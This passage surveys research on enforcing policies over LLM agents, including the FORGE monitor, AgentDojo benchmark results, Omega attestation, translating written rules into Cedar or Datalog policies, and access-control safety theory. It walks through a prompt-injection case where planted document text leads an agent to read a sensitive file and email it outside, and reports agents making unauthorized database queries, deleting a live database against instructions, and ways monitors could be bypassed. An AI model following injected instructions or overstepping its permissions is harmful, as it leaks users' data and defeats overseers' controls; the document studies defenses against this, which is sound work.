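The record is an *event graph*. Every message, tool call and tool result is a node, and an edge leads from each event to any later event it may have influenced. For example, a model's reply depends on every message in the history the model received, and a tool's result depends on the call. When two agents work in parallel, their events are linked only if a message or result connects them, regardless of which happened first. FORGE adds an edge wherever there may have been influence because a missing edge could let a harmful action through, although an unnecessary edge can block a harmless one.

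In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to summarize a document from an outside vendor. Somebody has planted instructions in the document to send internal data to an outside address. This kind of attack is known as *prompt injection*, and here the agent falls for it:

| Event | What happens |
|---|---|
| v0 | A system message sets up the agent |
| v1 | The user asks for a summary of the vendor's document |
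| v2 | The agent calls the tool that reads the document |
| v3 | The file system returns the document, with the planted instructions |
| v4 | The agent calls the same tool on a sensitive internal file |
| v5 | The file system returns that file |
| v6 | The agent tries to send an email to an outside address |

Before the email goes out, FORGE turns what it knows into facts. These can describe events, the links between events, or circumstances such as users' roles and existing approvals. Five facts matter here (with the names slightly changed):

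```
outside_email(v6)
untrusted_source(v3)
sensitive_source(v5)
depends(v6, v3)
depends(v6, v5)
```

FORGE's policies are written in Datalog, a database language whose rules derive new facts from existing ones. In a more readable notation, the policy for this example is:

```
tainted(X)  if  untrusted_source(X)
tainted(X)  if  depends(X, Y) and tainted(Y)

secret(X)   if  sensitive_source(X)
secret(X)   if  depends(X, Y) and secret(Y)

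deny(X)     if  outside_email(X) and tainted(X) and secret(X)
```

The vendor's document (v3) comes from an untrusted source, so it is tainted. The email (v6) depends on it, so the email is tainted too. The email also depends on the internal file (v5), which is secret, so the email counts as secret. All three conditions of the last rule now hold, so FORGE derives `deny(v6)`. It blocks the email and sends the agent an explanation, without having to recognize the planted instructions as an attack.

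The rules for `tainted` and `secret` are recursive, so they can apply to their own results. If one agent summarizes the vendor's document and a second agent drafts an email from the summary, the taint passes from the document to the summary and then to the draft. A policy that covered only one step would miss it. Evaluating the rules still always ends with a definite result, and the time it takes grows only polynomially with the number of facts.

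Policies can also contain rules that derive `allow`. If both `allow` and `deny` hold for an action, `deny` takes precedence (*deny-overrides*). If neither holds, FORGE applies the operator's chosen default.

The email rule is one of the stricter rules that a monitor has to enforce in place of secrecy. FORGE can detect that the internal file may have influenced the email, but not whether the email reveals anything from it. FORGE would also have blocked an email to an outsider about the weather if the agent had read both documents first.

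Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that an action never takes effect if the policy denies it, subject to two conditions. The first is complete mediation, which means that every action must pass through FORGE's checks. This fails if the agent's code can open a raw network connection, because the wrappers do not cover that route. The second is *faithful observation*, which means that the facts must correctly describe the events, their dependencies and the identities involved. This can fail if a function starts several tasks at once and FORGE judges an action before it has recorded all their messages. The guarantee also doesn't cover mistakes in the policy, because FORGE enforces a mistaken rule like any other.

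### How much protection costs

The largest security test used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, banking, travel and messaging tasks while some tool results contain planted instructions. Palumbo and colleagues ran each defense five times on 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked ones. The agent ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how easily current models fall for such attacks. In the configurations below, the software also repeated the user's request to the agent after each batch of tool results, which is itself a simple defense.

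| Added defense | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| Tool filter | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FORGE with the FIDES policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| FORGE with its own policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

FIDES, an earlier system, has a policy that forbids all consequential actions once the agent has read anything untrusted. FORGE's policy checks each part of an action separately. It can permit a payment after the agent has read a suspicious message if the user asked for a payment and the recipient comes from the user's request or another trusted source. This almost doubled the share of completed tasks at nearly the same level of security.

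The comparison with the tool filter is less favorable. The filter uses a language model to identify which tools the user's request calls for and removes the rest. It prevented most of the attacks and lowered ordinary task success by about 10 percentage points. FORGE's policy lowered task success by another 11 points while reducing successful attacks from 3.1% to 0.9%. That loss may be acceptable for an agent that moves money, but probably not for one that books meeting rooms.

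Most of the lost work seems to come from refusals the agent could not get past. FORGE refused at least one action in 151 of the 485 ordinary runs, and the agent completed only 36 of those.

The remaining 0.9% slightly overstates the danger. It amounts to 43 attacks, and the benchmark counted 33 of them as successes even though FORGE had blocked the attempt. In the other ten, the planted text got the agent to recommend a particular hotel in its final answer. FORGE did not check final answers in this test, so it had no action to block.

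The second test used MALADE, a system in which five agents search US drug labels to judge whether a class of drugs causes or prevents some outcome. An agent may query the Food and Drug Administration's database only after it has registered and received approval, and only for a user with the right role. With only prompts to guide them, the agents made 40 unauthorized queries in 15 trials, with at least one in every trial. With FORGE, no unauthorized queries went through. The monitor blocked 40 attempts, and the agents then registered and tried again. All 15 answers were correct both with and without FORGE.

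Approval in this test was close to a formality because FORGE's refusal message included instructions to call a specific registration tool and keep calling it until the agent got approval. The test therefore shows that FORGE can enforce the order of steps, but not that anybody considered whether a query was justified.

It also shows a practical way around the problem with promises. FORGE cannot force an agent to register, but it can withhold the data until the agent does. Northshore's monitor could likewise refuse Eastbay new bookings until the glider is back, which would work as long as Eastbay wants to book again.

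In the customer-service test, agents handled airline and retail requests under several pages of company rules. Palumbo and colleagues ran 164 tasks four times with each of three models (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview), with and without FORGE. The agents had the written rules in their prompts either way. FORGE raised average task success from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks.

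Blocking an action can help an agent finish its task. A wrongly cancelled flight spoils the result, but an agent that FORGE stops in time can still correct itself. Agents succeeded in 76% of the airline trials with a refusal and 82% of the retail ones, but in only 24% of the ordinary AgentDojo tasks with a refusal. The difference is probably due to the kind of refusal, since many in the airline and retail trials pointed to a missing step that the agent could then take, such as asking the customer to confirm.

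Task success scores also don't reflect some violations. Without FORGE, agents in 17 retail trials looked up products before verifying the customer's identity, and 13 of those trials still received full marks.

The checks themselves are fast. With 32 agents running at once, the median check took 0.19 milliseconds at the monitor and 0.72 as measured from the agent's side. Refusals cause longer delays, because the model then has to try again:

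| Test | Mean time without FORGE | Mean time with FORGE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline service | 67.1 s | 70.7 s | 5% |
| MALADE | 59.4 s | 67.3 s | 13% |
| AgentDojo | 5.9 s | 7.7 s | 30% |

The AgentDojo row compares FORGE's own policy with repeated requests alone. The cost of each MALADE trial rose by about 20%, from 5.9 to 7.1 cents.

### Privacy between agents

Palumbo and colleagues also tried FORGE on OpenClaw, a personal assistant that talks to several people on its owner's behalf. Its conversations share one memory, so it can reveal something the owner said in private when a manager asks about scheduling. The researchers split the assistant into four agents with separate memories, one each for the owner, the manager, the project team and an outside client. FORGE then checked every question and answer between the agents.

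In one scenario, the manager's agent asks whether Alex is free this week. The policy allows this question, so FORGE passes it to Alex's personal agent. The personal agent's first draft mentions doctor's appointments, dinner with Alex's parents and stress about a failed pitch. FORGE blocks the draft because a rule forbids giving reasons for being unavailable. The personal agent then rewrites the draft, seeing only that draft and the objection. Without the original records, it can't easily add anything new. The manager learns when Alex is busy and that Friday afternoon is open.

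FORGE uses a language model to decide whether an answer contains reasons. The model can miss a cleverly worded reference to an illness, which would reveal the private detail. Palumbo and colleagues did not measure how often this happens when someone is trying to fool the check. FORGE's guarantee covers how it applies the model's verdict, so it does not protect against a wrong verdict.

Another rule in the same deployment does not need a language model. The client's agent may receive results about an unreleased product only if a vice president's approval is in the event graph and the answer depends on that approval. The agent can't satisfy this rule without the approval, however it phrases its answer. Norms that can be written this way are much safer than rules about what a text means. Northshore's agreement to an article could be recorded as such an approval, but enforcing "don't reveal unpublished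 findings" would need a model to interpret each message.

### When the monitor runs on someone else's machines

Northshore can use FORGE to control its own agent and glider. But the monitor can stop Eastbay's agent from publishing only if it runs at Eastbay, where the administrators could switch it off or edit the policy without Northshore noticing.

In *Law-Governed Interaction* (2000), Minsky and Ungureanu proposed a way to govern agents that different organizations build and manage with little knowledge of one another. A separate *controller* handles each agent's messages, and all the controllers apply the same explicit rules, called the *law*. When Eastbay's agent asks for the glider, Eastbay's controller checks the request against the law and forwards it. Northshore's controller can check it again before delivery.

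No message has to pass through a central server, so the system can keep growing as laboratories join. In *Decentralized Regulation of Distributed Systems* (Minsky, 2007), this remains true even for laws that depend on past events. For example, if the survey's law allowed each member twenty requests a day, Eastbay's controller would count the requests from Eastbay's agent and reject the twenty-first.

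The controllers deal only with messages and ignore the code of the programs that send them, as Minsky emphasizes in *Bracing Heterogeneous Distributed Systems via Built-in Frameworks* (2014). This suits agents built on language models, whose behavior nobody can predict from their code. It also suits A2A, which hides each agent's inner workings from the others. But a law of this kind can't stop a researcher at Eastbay from publishing the results by hand.

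Both laboratories also have to trust the controllers. If Eastbay runs its own, Northshore still has to trust Eastbay. If a third party runs them all, both laboratories depend on it for every message.

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono et al., 2025) describes Omega, a system that uses hardware to reduce the need for this trust. Omega runs agents inside a *confidential virtual machine*. The processor encrypts the machine's memory, so the company that operates the computer can't read or alter it. The hardware can also produce a signed report of which software it has started (*remote attestation*).

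If Northshore wanted to check an Omega system that ran Eastbay's agent, the procedure would be roughly this:

1. Northshore sends a fresh random number, so that nobody can answer with an old report.
2. Omega returns a report, signed by the hardware, that contains the number and lets Northshore check digital fingerprints of the enforcing software.
3. Northshore compares the fingerprints with those of the version it has agreed to, and sets up an encrypted connection.
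4. After each task, Omega sends a shorter report that covers the agent, the model, the policies, the input and the result.

Omega doesn't have to measure the whole platform again for every task. Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds and attesting the model took another 15.6, while attesting a task's input and output took about 0.2 seconds.

Omega enforces policies from outside the agent, checking each MCP call and A2A message before forwarding it. A policy can restrict which servers and agents the agent may contact and which functions it may call, with what arguments and how many times. It can also require a person's approval. Omega records its decisions in a log that reveals any later tampering. Each check took about 40 milliseconds, less than 2.5% of the model's response time.

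Bodea and colleagues tested the policies against five kinds of attack by planted instructions, such as leaking private data or repeating a purchase. The attacks succeeded 90% to 100% of the time without a policy and never with one. The researchers designed both the attacks and the policies, so the result shows that Omega enforces a rule that fits the attack, but not that people will think of the right rule in advance. One kind of attack changed the amount of a bank transfer. The defense was to ask the user for confirmation, which works only if the user reads the amount.

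Blocking an attack also didn't fully restore the agent's usefulness. The strongest of the three models chose the correct tool call 99% of the time without planted instructions, 71.2% with them, and 81% when the policy was also in force. The weakest model's rates were 76%, 18.3% and 27.3%.

Bodea and colleagues used a theorem prover to verify the attestation protocol. If a report passes the user's checks, the result came from a genuine Omega system, provided that the hardware works correctly. However, they tested the prototype without the design's hardware barrier between the agents and the enforcing software, and without the startup procedure that measures each component as it loads. The tests therefore provide stronger evidence for the policy engine than for the isolation around it.

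Omega also doesn't defend against physical attacks, or against *side-channel* attacks, which infer secrets from traces such as timing. Bodea and colleagues designed it for a cloud company whose software may be compromised. If the computer stood in Eastbay's own basement, Eastbay could also attack it physically, so the two laboratories would do better to rent a machine from a company that has no interest in their data.

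## How accurately can written instructions be turned into formal policies?

People write contracts, manuals and requests in ordinary language, but a monitor enforces only the formal version, including any mistakes in the translation. Until recently, someone who knew the policy language had to translate them by hand. Language models can now draft the rules, so checking them is harder than writing them.

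### When is a translation correct?

Palumbo and colleagues, who built FORGE, set two requirements for a translated policy. *Coverage* means every relevant requirement in the text has a formal rule. *Faithfulness* means every formal rule follows from the requirement it encodes. Suppose the laboratories' agreement limits Eastbay to twelve glider hours a week and bars it from booking during an oil spill. Omitting the spill rule would violate coverage, while adding a ban on weekend bookings would violate faithfulness, because the agreement doesn't mention weekends.

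*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) proposes a stricter test called *mutual entailment*. If N is the text and P is the formal policy, the test is:

```
for every action, in every state the system can reach:
    N permits the action  if and only if  P permits it
```

No program can directly check whether a formal policy matches the written instructions, because English is ambiguous and somebody must first decide what the instructions permit. If a language model decides, the check is only probably right. The formal policy also needs definitions that the text rarely supplies, such as which data are "sensitive" or which websites are "trusted". Researchers don't yet know how to limit how far a translation may stray from its source.

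Palumbo and colleagues tested a pipeline that approximates these checks. It splits the text into numbered requirements and makes each rule cite one, so software can find any requirement or rule that has no counterpart. A model then translates each rule back into English without access to the original text, which keeps it from reading the intended meaning into a badly written rule. Finally, the pipeline revises the policy until its decisions on recorded actions match those of a language-model judge.

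They ran the pipeline five times on an airline's customer-service policy and tested each translation on three new tasks, with five trials per task. The hand-written policy passed all 15 trials. Two of the translations also passed all 15, and the others passed 14, 13 and 10.

Seven of the eight failures were on one task, where the translated policies blocked a legitimate cancellation. The airline accepts cancellations on several grounds, such as a business-class ticket or a booking made within the past day. Only customers who rely on travel insurance need a covered reason, such as illness. The main error in the translated policies was requiring a covered reason from every customer.

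Comparison with the judge did not reveal this error, because every translation agreed with the judge on all the recorded actions. The judge had classified all three attempted cancellations in the recordings as violations, so a rule against all cancellations would have matched its classifications. Tests of a translation therefore need examples of what the policy should allow as well as what it should deny.

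Back-translation has done fairly well on simpler material. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) describes a system that extracted access rules from 714 policy sentences. Its back-translation check flagged about 75 of the sentences (10.5%) for a person to review, and these contained 26 of the 31 errors. The system runs on a single local server, so an organization can use it without sending a confidential agreement to an outside company.

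### From documents to Cedar rules

Cedar is an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services. Its rules permit or forbid actions, and a denial takes precedence, as in FORGE. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, describe a pipeline that writes Cedar rules from an agent's instructions, its tool descriptions and an organization's policy documents:

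1. Ordinary software derives a *schema* from the tool descriptions. The schema lists the actions and data that rules may refer to.
2. A language model, the *generator*, drafts the rules.
3. A "hard critic" uses Cedar's own tools to find syntax errors, names missing from the schema, contradictions, and rules that have no effect.
4. A "soft critic", which is another language model, judges whether the rules match the meaning of the text.
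5. The generator revises the draft in response to both critics, and the cycle repeats.

The hard critic would reject a rule about a nonexistent glider tool. But if the generator wrote 21 hours instead of 12, the rule would still be valid Cedar, and only the soft critic could detect the error.

Mondl and colleagues tested the pipeline on MedAgentBench, a set of 300 tasks in which agents look up patient records and order treatment. The benchmark has no safety policy, so they used one from *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026). Hong and colleagues had used language models to produce 88 requirements. They judged 57 within scope and 34 of those enforceable by code. They wrote checks for 23 of the 34. The benchmark already enforced one of the other eleven, and the remaining ten needed medical expertise, such as knowing the right dosage units for each drug.

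Mondl and colleagues report that their Cedar rules cover more of the policy than the 23 hand-written checks, but they don't count the requirements covered. Their evidence is the share of recorded runs that the Cedar rules would have blocked:

| Tasks | What the agent used | Runs that broke a hand-written rule | Runs blocked by Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | General web requests | 39.0% | 30.3% |
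| Ordinary | Dedicated tools | 23.0% | 57.7% |
| Ordinary | Dedicated tools with hand-written checks | 0% | 55.7% |
| Adversarial | General web requests | 78.0% | 72.0% |
| Adversarial | Dedicated tools | 62.0% | 82.0% |
| Adversarial | Dedicated tools with hand-written checks | 0% | 85.7% |

The Cedar figures are lower in both rows for general web requests, although the paper describes them as consistently higher. A high figure is also hard to interpret, because a policy that banned all changes would have scored 100%. When an agent tried to change a record, the Cedar rules blocked 94% to 100% of the runs, even on ordinary tasks that weren't designed to provoke violations.

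Many of these blocks came from two rules that require the agent to restate the patient's identity and get the user's confirmation before writing. A live agent could have gone back and asked, but Mondl and colleagues replayed old recordings, so they couldn't see whether agents would recover. They also didn't measure task completion. We therefore can't tell from the block rates whether a policy has broader coverage or is too strict.

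The published rules are better evidence of how much of the policy was covered. They address only four of its eight sections, because the other four concern things like how the agent presents itself and discusses clinical decisions. In the privacy section, two of the seven requirements have rules. The results list 29 rules that blocked something. Of these, 15 come from the policy text, and a language model copied the other 14 from the program code of Hong and colleagues.

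The effect of a missing rule depends on the policy's default. The Cedar policy permits everything that no rule forbids, so an agent can take any prohibited action that the translator overlooked. Northshore's glider policy denies every outside request that no rule permits, so a missing rule there would block legitimate work.

Cedar does not keep a record of earlier actions, so a separate program reads the conversation and gives Cedar information such as whether the user has confirmed a change. Cedar's tools can check how a rule uses that information, but not whether it is correct.

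### What happens to "reasonable use"?

Translating a vague term into a formal policy requires choosing a precise meaning for it, and that choice is easy to overlook. The medical policy tells agents to retrieve only what they need. In Cedar, this became a ban on requesting more than 50 records at a time. An agent may therefore take 50 records when it needs only one, but can't get 60 in one request even if it needs them all.

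Another requirement allows access to health information only for patient care. The Cedar rule checks whether the "purpose" field of a request contains the words "patient care". An agent with a different purpose could enter those words.

Suppose the laboratories' agreement contains the sentence "Each member shall make reasonable use of the glider." Here are three possible translations:

```
A.  DENY  if the member's total for the week would exceed 12 hours
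B.  DENY  if the stated purpose is not the joint survey
C.  DENY  if another member has asked for the same hours
```

They give different answers to these three requests from Eastbay, assuming that it has no other bookings that week and states its purpose honestly:

| Request | A: hours | B: purpose | C: competing requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten hours to film a shipwreck for a magazine, while the glider is idle | Permit | Deny | Permit |
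| Fourteen hours of survey work, while the glider is idle | Deny | Permit | Permit |
| Six hours of survey work, at a time Northshore also wants | Permit | Permit | Deny |

If the laboratories adopted all three rules together, the monitor would deny all three requests. Each translation produces a rule for the sentence, so a simple coverage check would accept any of them. The sentence is too ambiguous to show which translation is right, so the laboratories have to decide, preferably before a model translates it.

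A precise rule can also be too narrow. Hong and colleagues discuss an airline policy that forbids agents from offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. One enforceable substitute would block compensation until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation", so a customer who wrote "I want my money back" would not receive any.

Across three benchmarks, Hong and colleagues judged that code could enforce 93 of 126 requirements, and that 88 of those needed only simple checks, such as whether a ticket belongs to the customer. The others mostly concerned tone, made-up information, the order of steps in a conversation, and judgments that take common sense. But all three policies had fairly specific rules to begin with. Of 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security, 49 contained no policy and 19 offered only broad goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe". *Executable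 Governance for AI* (2025), which describes a pipeline for translating written policies into rules, warns that ambiguous language can produce incomplete or incorrect rules.

### What does VeriGuard prove?

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) proves that a generated policy meets a specification. A language model turns a request into a Python function that permits or denies actions, along with formal conditions that the function must satisfy. The system also looks for ambiguities and asks the user about them. For "reasonable use", it might ask whether there is a weekly limit. If no user is available, the system picks the most plausible reading.

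VeriGuard then tests the function and passes it to Nagini, a program that tries to prove statements of this form:

```
{precondition}  policy function  {postcondition}
```

If the precondition holds when the function starts, the postcondition must hold when it finishes. For the glider, the precondition could be that the hours are not negative, and the postcondition that the function returns "deny" whenever the total exceeds twelve. A proof shows this for all non-negative hours, not just the particular numbers used in a test.

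The proof shows that the code satisfies the formal conditions, but not that the conditions match the original sentence. If the model misreads "twelve hours a week" as "twelve hours a month" in both the code and the conditions, the proof will succeed even though the policy is wrong. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that a user has to check the conditions by hand. While the agent runs, a language model also extracts the function's inputs, such as the number of hours, so a correct function can still receive the wrong number.

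In a test with Gemini 2.5 Flash, VeriGuard lowered the average success rate of attacks from 51.9% to zero and raised task completion under attack from 42.1% to 63.3%. A language model that judged each action without generating any code also stopped every attack, but agents then completed only 40.2% of their tasks. When the researchers added VeriGuard's steps one at a time, the attack success rate reached zero before they added the proof step. The test doesn't show that the proofs prevented any attacks, though they could still matter in cases outside the benchmark.

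### Who writes the policy?

The people who best know what they want from an agent often can't write a formal policy. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 59 papers, 21 production systems and 26 security plugins. They found that the author of a policy largely determines its language, and that the language largely determines how reliably software enforces it:

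| Author | Usual language | Usual enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| End users | Ordinary language | The agent's own model tries to comply |
| Developers and administrators | Settings files or program code | Software outside the model |
| Security experts | Specialized policy languages | Software outside the model |
| Language models, with human review | Formal or learned rules | Often a second model; no production systems |

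The programming agent Claude Code reads users' instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md. An attacker may be trying to mislead the same model that interprets this file. End users were not the expected policy authors in any of the 13 papers on writing policies.

End users can get reliable enforcement for rules that fit into a list or a setting, but not for a sentence like the one about reasonable use. Two of Wang and colleagues' four examples of user-written policies are Claude Code's list of blocked commands and the permission settings in GitHub's Copilot, and software enforces both. Their conclusion that end users have no path to reliable enforcement is therefore a little too strong.

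Automatic translation could close this gap, and Wang and colleagues recommend more research on it. They also cite an earlier system, AgentSpec, whose generated rules included only about 71% of the necessary constraints. *Sapien* (2026), however, presents a system that writes a policy from each user's request, and suggests that current models can provide strong protection without people writing or auditing the rules. Its evaluation covers task performance and whether a completely hijacked agent could still carry out an attack. That may be enough for a personal assistant, but Northshore also needs to know that the rules match what it agreed with Eastbay.

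### Should some rules remain instructions?

Some rules are better left in ordinary language. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, gives the example of preventing sycophancy, where a model flatters users or agrees with them too readily. Nobody has defined sycophancy precisely, so the best available methods only make it less likely. A rigid formal rule might block good answers and miss bad ones.

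Models are also getting better at following instructions. In the airline tests by Hong and colleagues, where agents had the full policy in their prompts, GPT-4o broke at least one enforceable rule in 52% of runs, compared with 20% for the newer GPT-5. Instructions can also help an agent choose a permitted action first, instead of trying a forbidden one and having to start again.

Written instructions guide a model but don't guarantee that it will comply. Baracaldo calls reliance on them "Pretty Please" enforcement, and describes a programming agent that deleted a company's live database despite clear instructions not to change anything. Even GPT-5 broke enforceable rules in 20% to 23% of runs on ordinary tasks with dedicated tools, and in 62% when the user was trying to manipulate it. Newer models probably do better, but even one failure may be unacceptable when an action can't be undone.

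The two methods work well together. Hong and colleagues kept the written policy in the prompt and added code for the rules that code could enforce. This ruled out violations of those rules, and agents completed at least as many tasks as before. GPT-5's success rate rose from 68% to 70% on the airline tasks, a difference that could be due to chance, and from 59% to 72% on the in-car assistant tasks.

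## Do the rules of several owners fit together?

Northshore and Eastbay can each write sensible rules that don't work together. Nicol and colleagues list two checks that can reveal this problem before work starts. *Consistency* means that the parties can meet all the norms at once. *Compliance* means that a party's own policies comply with the norms that apply to it. Neither check shows Northshore whether Eastbay later follows its own policies.

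### Consistency and compliance

*KONT* (Kafalı, Ajmeri and Singh, 2017) formally defines consistency for the kinds of norm that Singh described. A set of norms is inconsistent if it commits or authorizes a party to do something and also prohibits that party from doing it, under conditions that can hold at the same time. The party may owe the two norms to different people.

Suppose Eastbay has promised Northshore to bring the glider back on request, and has agreed with the harbor authority not to move any vehicle during a storm:

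```
commitment:   IF Northshore asks for the glider   Eastbay must move it
prohibition:  IF there is a storm                 Eastbay must not move it
```

Neither condition implies the other, so the conflict is easy to overlook. KONT finds it because every norm includes its narrower versions. A promise to return the glider on request includes a promise to return it on request during a storm, which the second norm forbids. Adding "and there is no storm" to the promise removes the conflict.

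To check whether its policy complies with a prohibition, Eastbay looks for a situation in which the policy allows what the norm forbids. A policy of publishing whatever its reviewer approves fails, because the reviewer could approve an article that Northshore has never seen. To comply with a commitment, the policy must let the agent do what Eastbay promised. A policy of never moving the glider at night fails if Northshore can ask for it at midnight.

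### Can a right reach the wrong party?

When users can pass rights on to others, a list of current permissions doesn't show who might hold those rights later. The *safety question* is whether a right could ever reach someone who should not have it.

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) proves that no algorithm can answer this for every system. The proof uses a table of rights with a row for each subject (a user or program) and a column for each object (such as a file). Subjects also count as objects, so they can have rights over themselves and each other. Each command that changes the table checks whether certain rights are present, then adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. For example, one command lets a file's owner give a friend the right to read it.

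The proof shows that such a table can simulate any computer. A *Turing machine* is a mathematical model of a computer. It has a head that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time, and it changes state according to fixed rules. Mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no algorithm can decide, for every such machine, whether it will ever reach its final state.

Harrison and colleagues represent each cell of the tape by a subject that owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the subject has over itself. The cell under the head has one more such right, which stands for the machine's state, and the last cell has a right called "end". Here is a tape that reads W X Y Z, with the head on the second cell and the machine in state q:

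| | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | W | own | | |
| s2 | | X, q | own | |
| s3 | | | Y | own |
| s4 | | | | Z, end |

Suppose the machine has the rule "in state q, on reading X, write V, move left and go to state p". The matching command is:

```
for subjects s and t:
  IF    s owns t, and t has the rights q and X over itself
  THEN  delete q and X from t's rights over itself
        add V to t's rights over itself
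        add p to s's rights over itself
```

The other rules become commands in the same way. If the head moves right beyond the last cell, the command creates a new subject. At most one command can apply at any time, so the table goes through the same steps as the machine. The right that stands for the final state appears only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that answered the safety question for every table could therefore determine whether any given machine reaches its final state, which no algorithm can do.

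The result rules out a single procedure that works for all systems, but it doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular system is safe. Harrison and colleagues add that, for at least one fixed set of commands, no procedure works for every starting table.

In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later found two errors in the 1976 paper, but neither affects this proof. One was the assumption, in a simpler case, that deletions can't contribute to a leak. They can, because taking away a right and then giving it back is a leak under the 1976 definition. Tripunitara and Li corrected the argument and showed that the safety question remains undecidable under a more natural definition, which counts only rights that were missing at the start.

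### Systems that software can check

Some restrictions on a system let software answer the safety question faster than others do. Of the running times in the table below, linear and cubic are usually practical. No fast method is known for NP-complete problems, and PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard.

| System | Difficulty of the safety question |
|---|---|
| The general 1976 model | No algorithm |
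| The same model, with no commands that create subjects or objects | PSPACE-complete |
| The same model, with one operation per command | NP-complete |
| The take-grant model | Linear time |
| The Graham–Denning model of discretionary access control | Cubic time |
| Role-based access control | PSPACE-complete in general |
| Trust management with the RT languages | Cubic time |

The first three results come from Harrison and colleagues, who considered the one-operation model unrealistic. In that model, no command can both create a file and make somebody its owner. The Graham–Denning result comes from Li and Tripunitara's *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, where they call it a myth that safety is undecidable whenever owners control access to their own resources. In *Towards Formal Verification of Role-Based Access Control Policies*, Jha, Li and colleagues proved the result for roles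 and found that several restricted versions are just as hard.

*Trust management* is the closest of these to the laboratories' situation. Each organization issues statements about who has which role, and can build on the statements of others. Li, Mitchell and Winsborough, in *Beyond Proof-of-compliance*, use the example of a company whose managers can pass on access, but only to employees. With the glider, the statements would be:

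```
steerers include  every Northshore pilot
steerers include  anyone a pilot names who is also a survey member
members include   every Northshore pilot
members include   everyone on Eastbay's staff
```

A stranger named Eve could one day steer the glider, because Eastbay could hire her and a pilot could then name her. Only survey members could ever steer it, provided that nobody adds a statement about steerers or removes the one that makes pilots members. Li and colleagues use the term *containment* for the kind of question that asks whether everyone who could steer must be a member. They consider it more useful than asking about a particular person, because nobody can list in advance everyone who should be kept out.

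The question about Eve takes at most cubic time. Additional statements can only add people to roles, so the software assumes that outsiders make every statement they are able to make, and then looks at who gets in. Containment is harder to check, because either adding or removing a statement can break it. Its difficulty depends on the language:

- If statements can only add a person or a whole role, checking takes polynomial time.
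- If they can also require two roles at once ("who is also a survey member"), the problem is coNP-complete, which is about as hard as NP-complete.
- If they can instead rely on people chosen by the holders of a role ("anyone a pilot names"), it is PSPACE-complete.
- With both features, as in the glider example, an algorithm still exists, but it may have to consider counterexamples exponentially larger than the policy.

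These are worst cases, and Nicol and colleagues point out that many analyses that are intractable in theory are feasible in practice. Northshore could repeat the containment check before each change to its own statements, while assuming that Eastbay may change its statements at any time. Repeating the check would also make up for a gap in the RT languages, which can't express a rule that nobody may hold two particular roles at once.

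### Ways to combine two policies

If two policies apply to the same request, the software needs a way to combine their verdicts. Under *deny-overrides*, which FORGE and Cedar use, any denial blocks the request. Under *permit-overrides*, any permission allows it. Under *priority*, the higher-ranked policy's verdict applies whenever that policy has a matching rule. Under *intersection*, every policy must permit the request. Under a *ceiling*, the owner's policy must permit the request, and another policy may only add restrictions.

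Suppose both laboratories have a policy for the same data, and Northshore ranks first or sets the ceiling where that matters. With denial as the default, the results are:

| Northshore | Eastbay | Deny-overrides | Permit-overrides | Priority | Intersection | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | Deny | Deny | Permit | Permit | Deny | Deny |
| Deny | Permit | Deny | Permit | Deny | Deny | Deny |
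| Permit | No rule | Permit | Permit | Permit | Deny | Permit |
| No rule | Permit | Permit | Permit | Permit | Deny | Deny |

Deny-overrides gives each laboratory a veto, but only if it has written a rule. Intersection also protects a laboratory that forgot to write one, but it blocks everybody until that laboratory does. Permit-overrides could be useful during an oil spill, when a delay may do more damage than a disclosure. At other times it would let either laboratory give away the other's data. Priority settles every conflict between policies, but the laboratories must first agree on who ranks higher.

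### A ceiling that agents can only narrow

An agent often works with a person's login, which can reach far more data than its task requires. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement (OBPE), a system that sits between the agent and the data source. The data's owner writes a policy that sets the most any agent may do. An agent's builder can add a policy for that agent, but can't restore anything the owner has withheld.

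OBPE combines the details of the policies as well as their verdicts. Suppose Eastbay lets visiting agents read up to 500 current records at a time, without the positions of its buoys. Northshore limits its own agent to 100 records at a time, all from this year. If the agent asks for 1,000 records from all years, OBPE returns at most 100 from this year, without the positions. It applies the lowest limit and every filter, and returns only the fields that both policies allow. The order of the rules doesn't matter. A policy can also *defer* a request until a person decides. A denial overrides a deferral, which overrides a permission.

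Millstone and colleagues prove that, for each call:

```
what the agent may do under both policies
    ⊆  what it could do under the owner's policy alone
```

The proof holds only if the agent can't change its identity or bypass OBPE, and the data source applies all the filters together. The second condition failed during the paper's own test. In 116 trials, the simulated database couldn't process the combined query properly, and in 65 of these it used a broader filter than it should have. Excluding all 116 trials barely changed the estimated benefit.

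The test had 71 tasks in simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two business systems. The agents used four models that are now old, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They had written rules for handling data in both conditions:

| Result | Written rules only | Written rules and OBPE |
|---|---|---|
| Protected data exposed or forbidden change made | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Requested task completed | 79.1% | 60.9% |
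| Allowed work completed without a leak | 22.0% | 58.9% |

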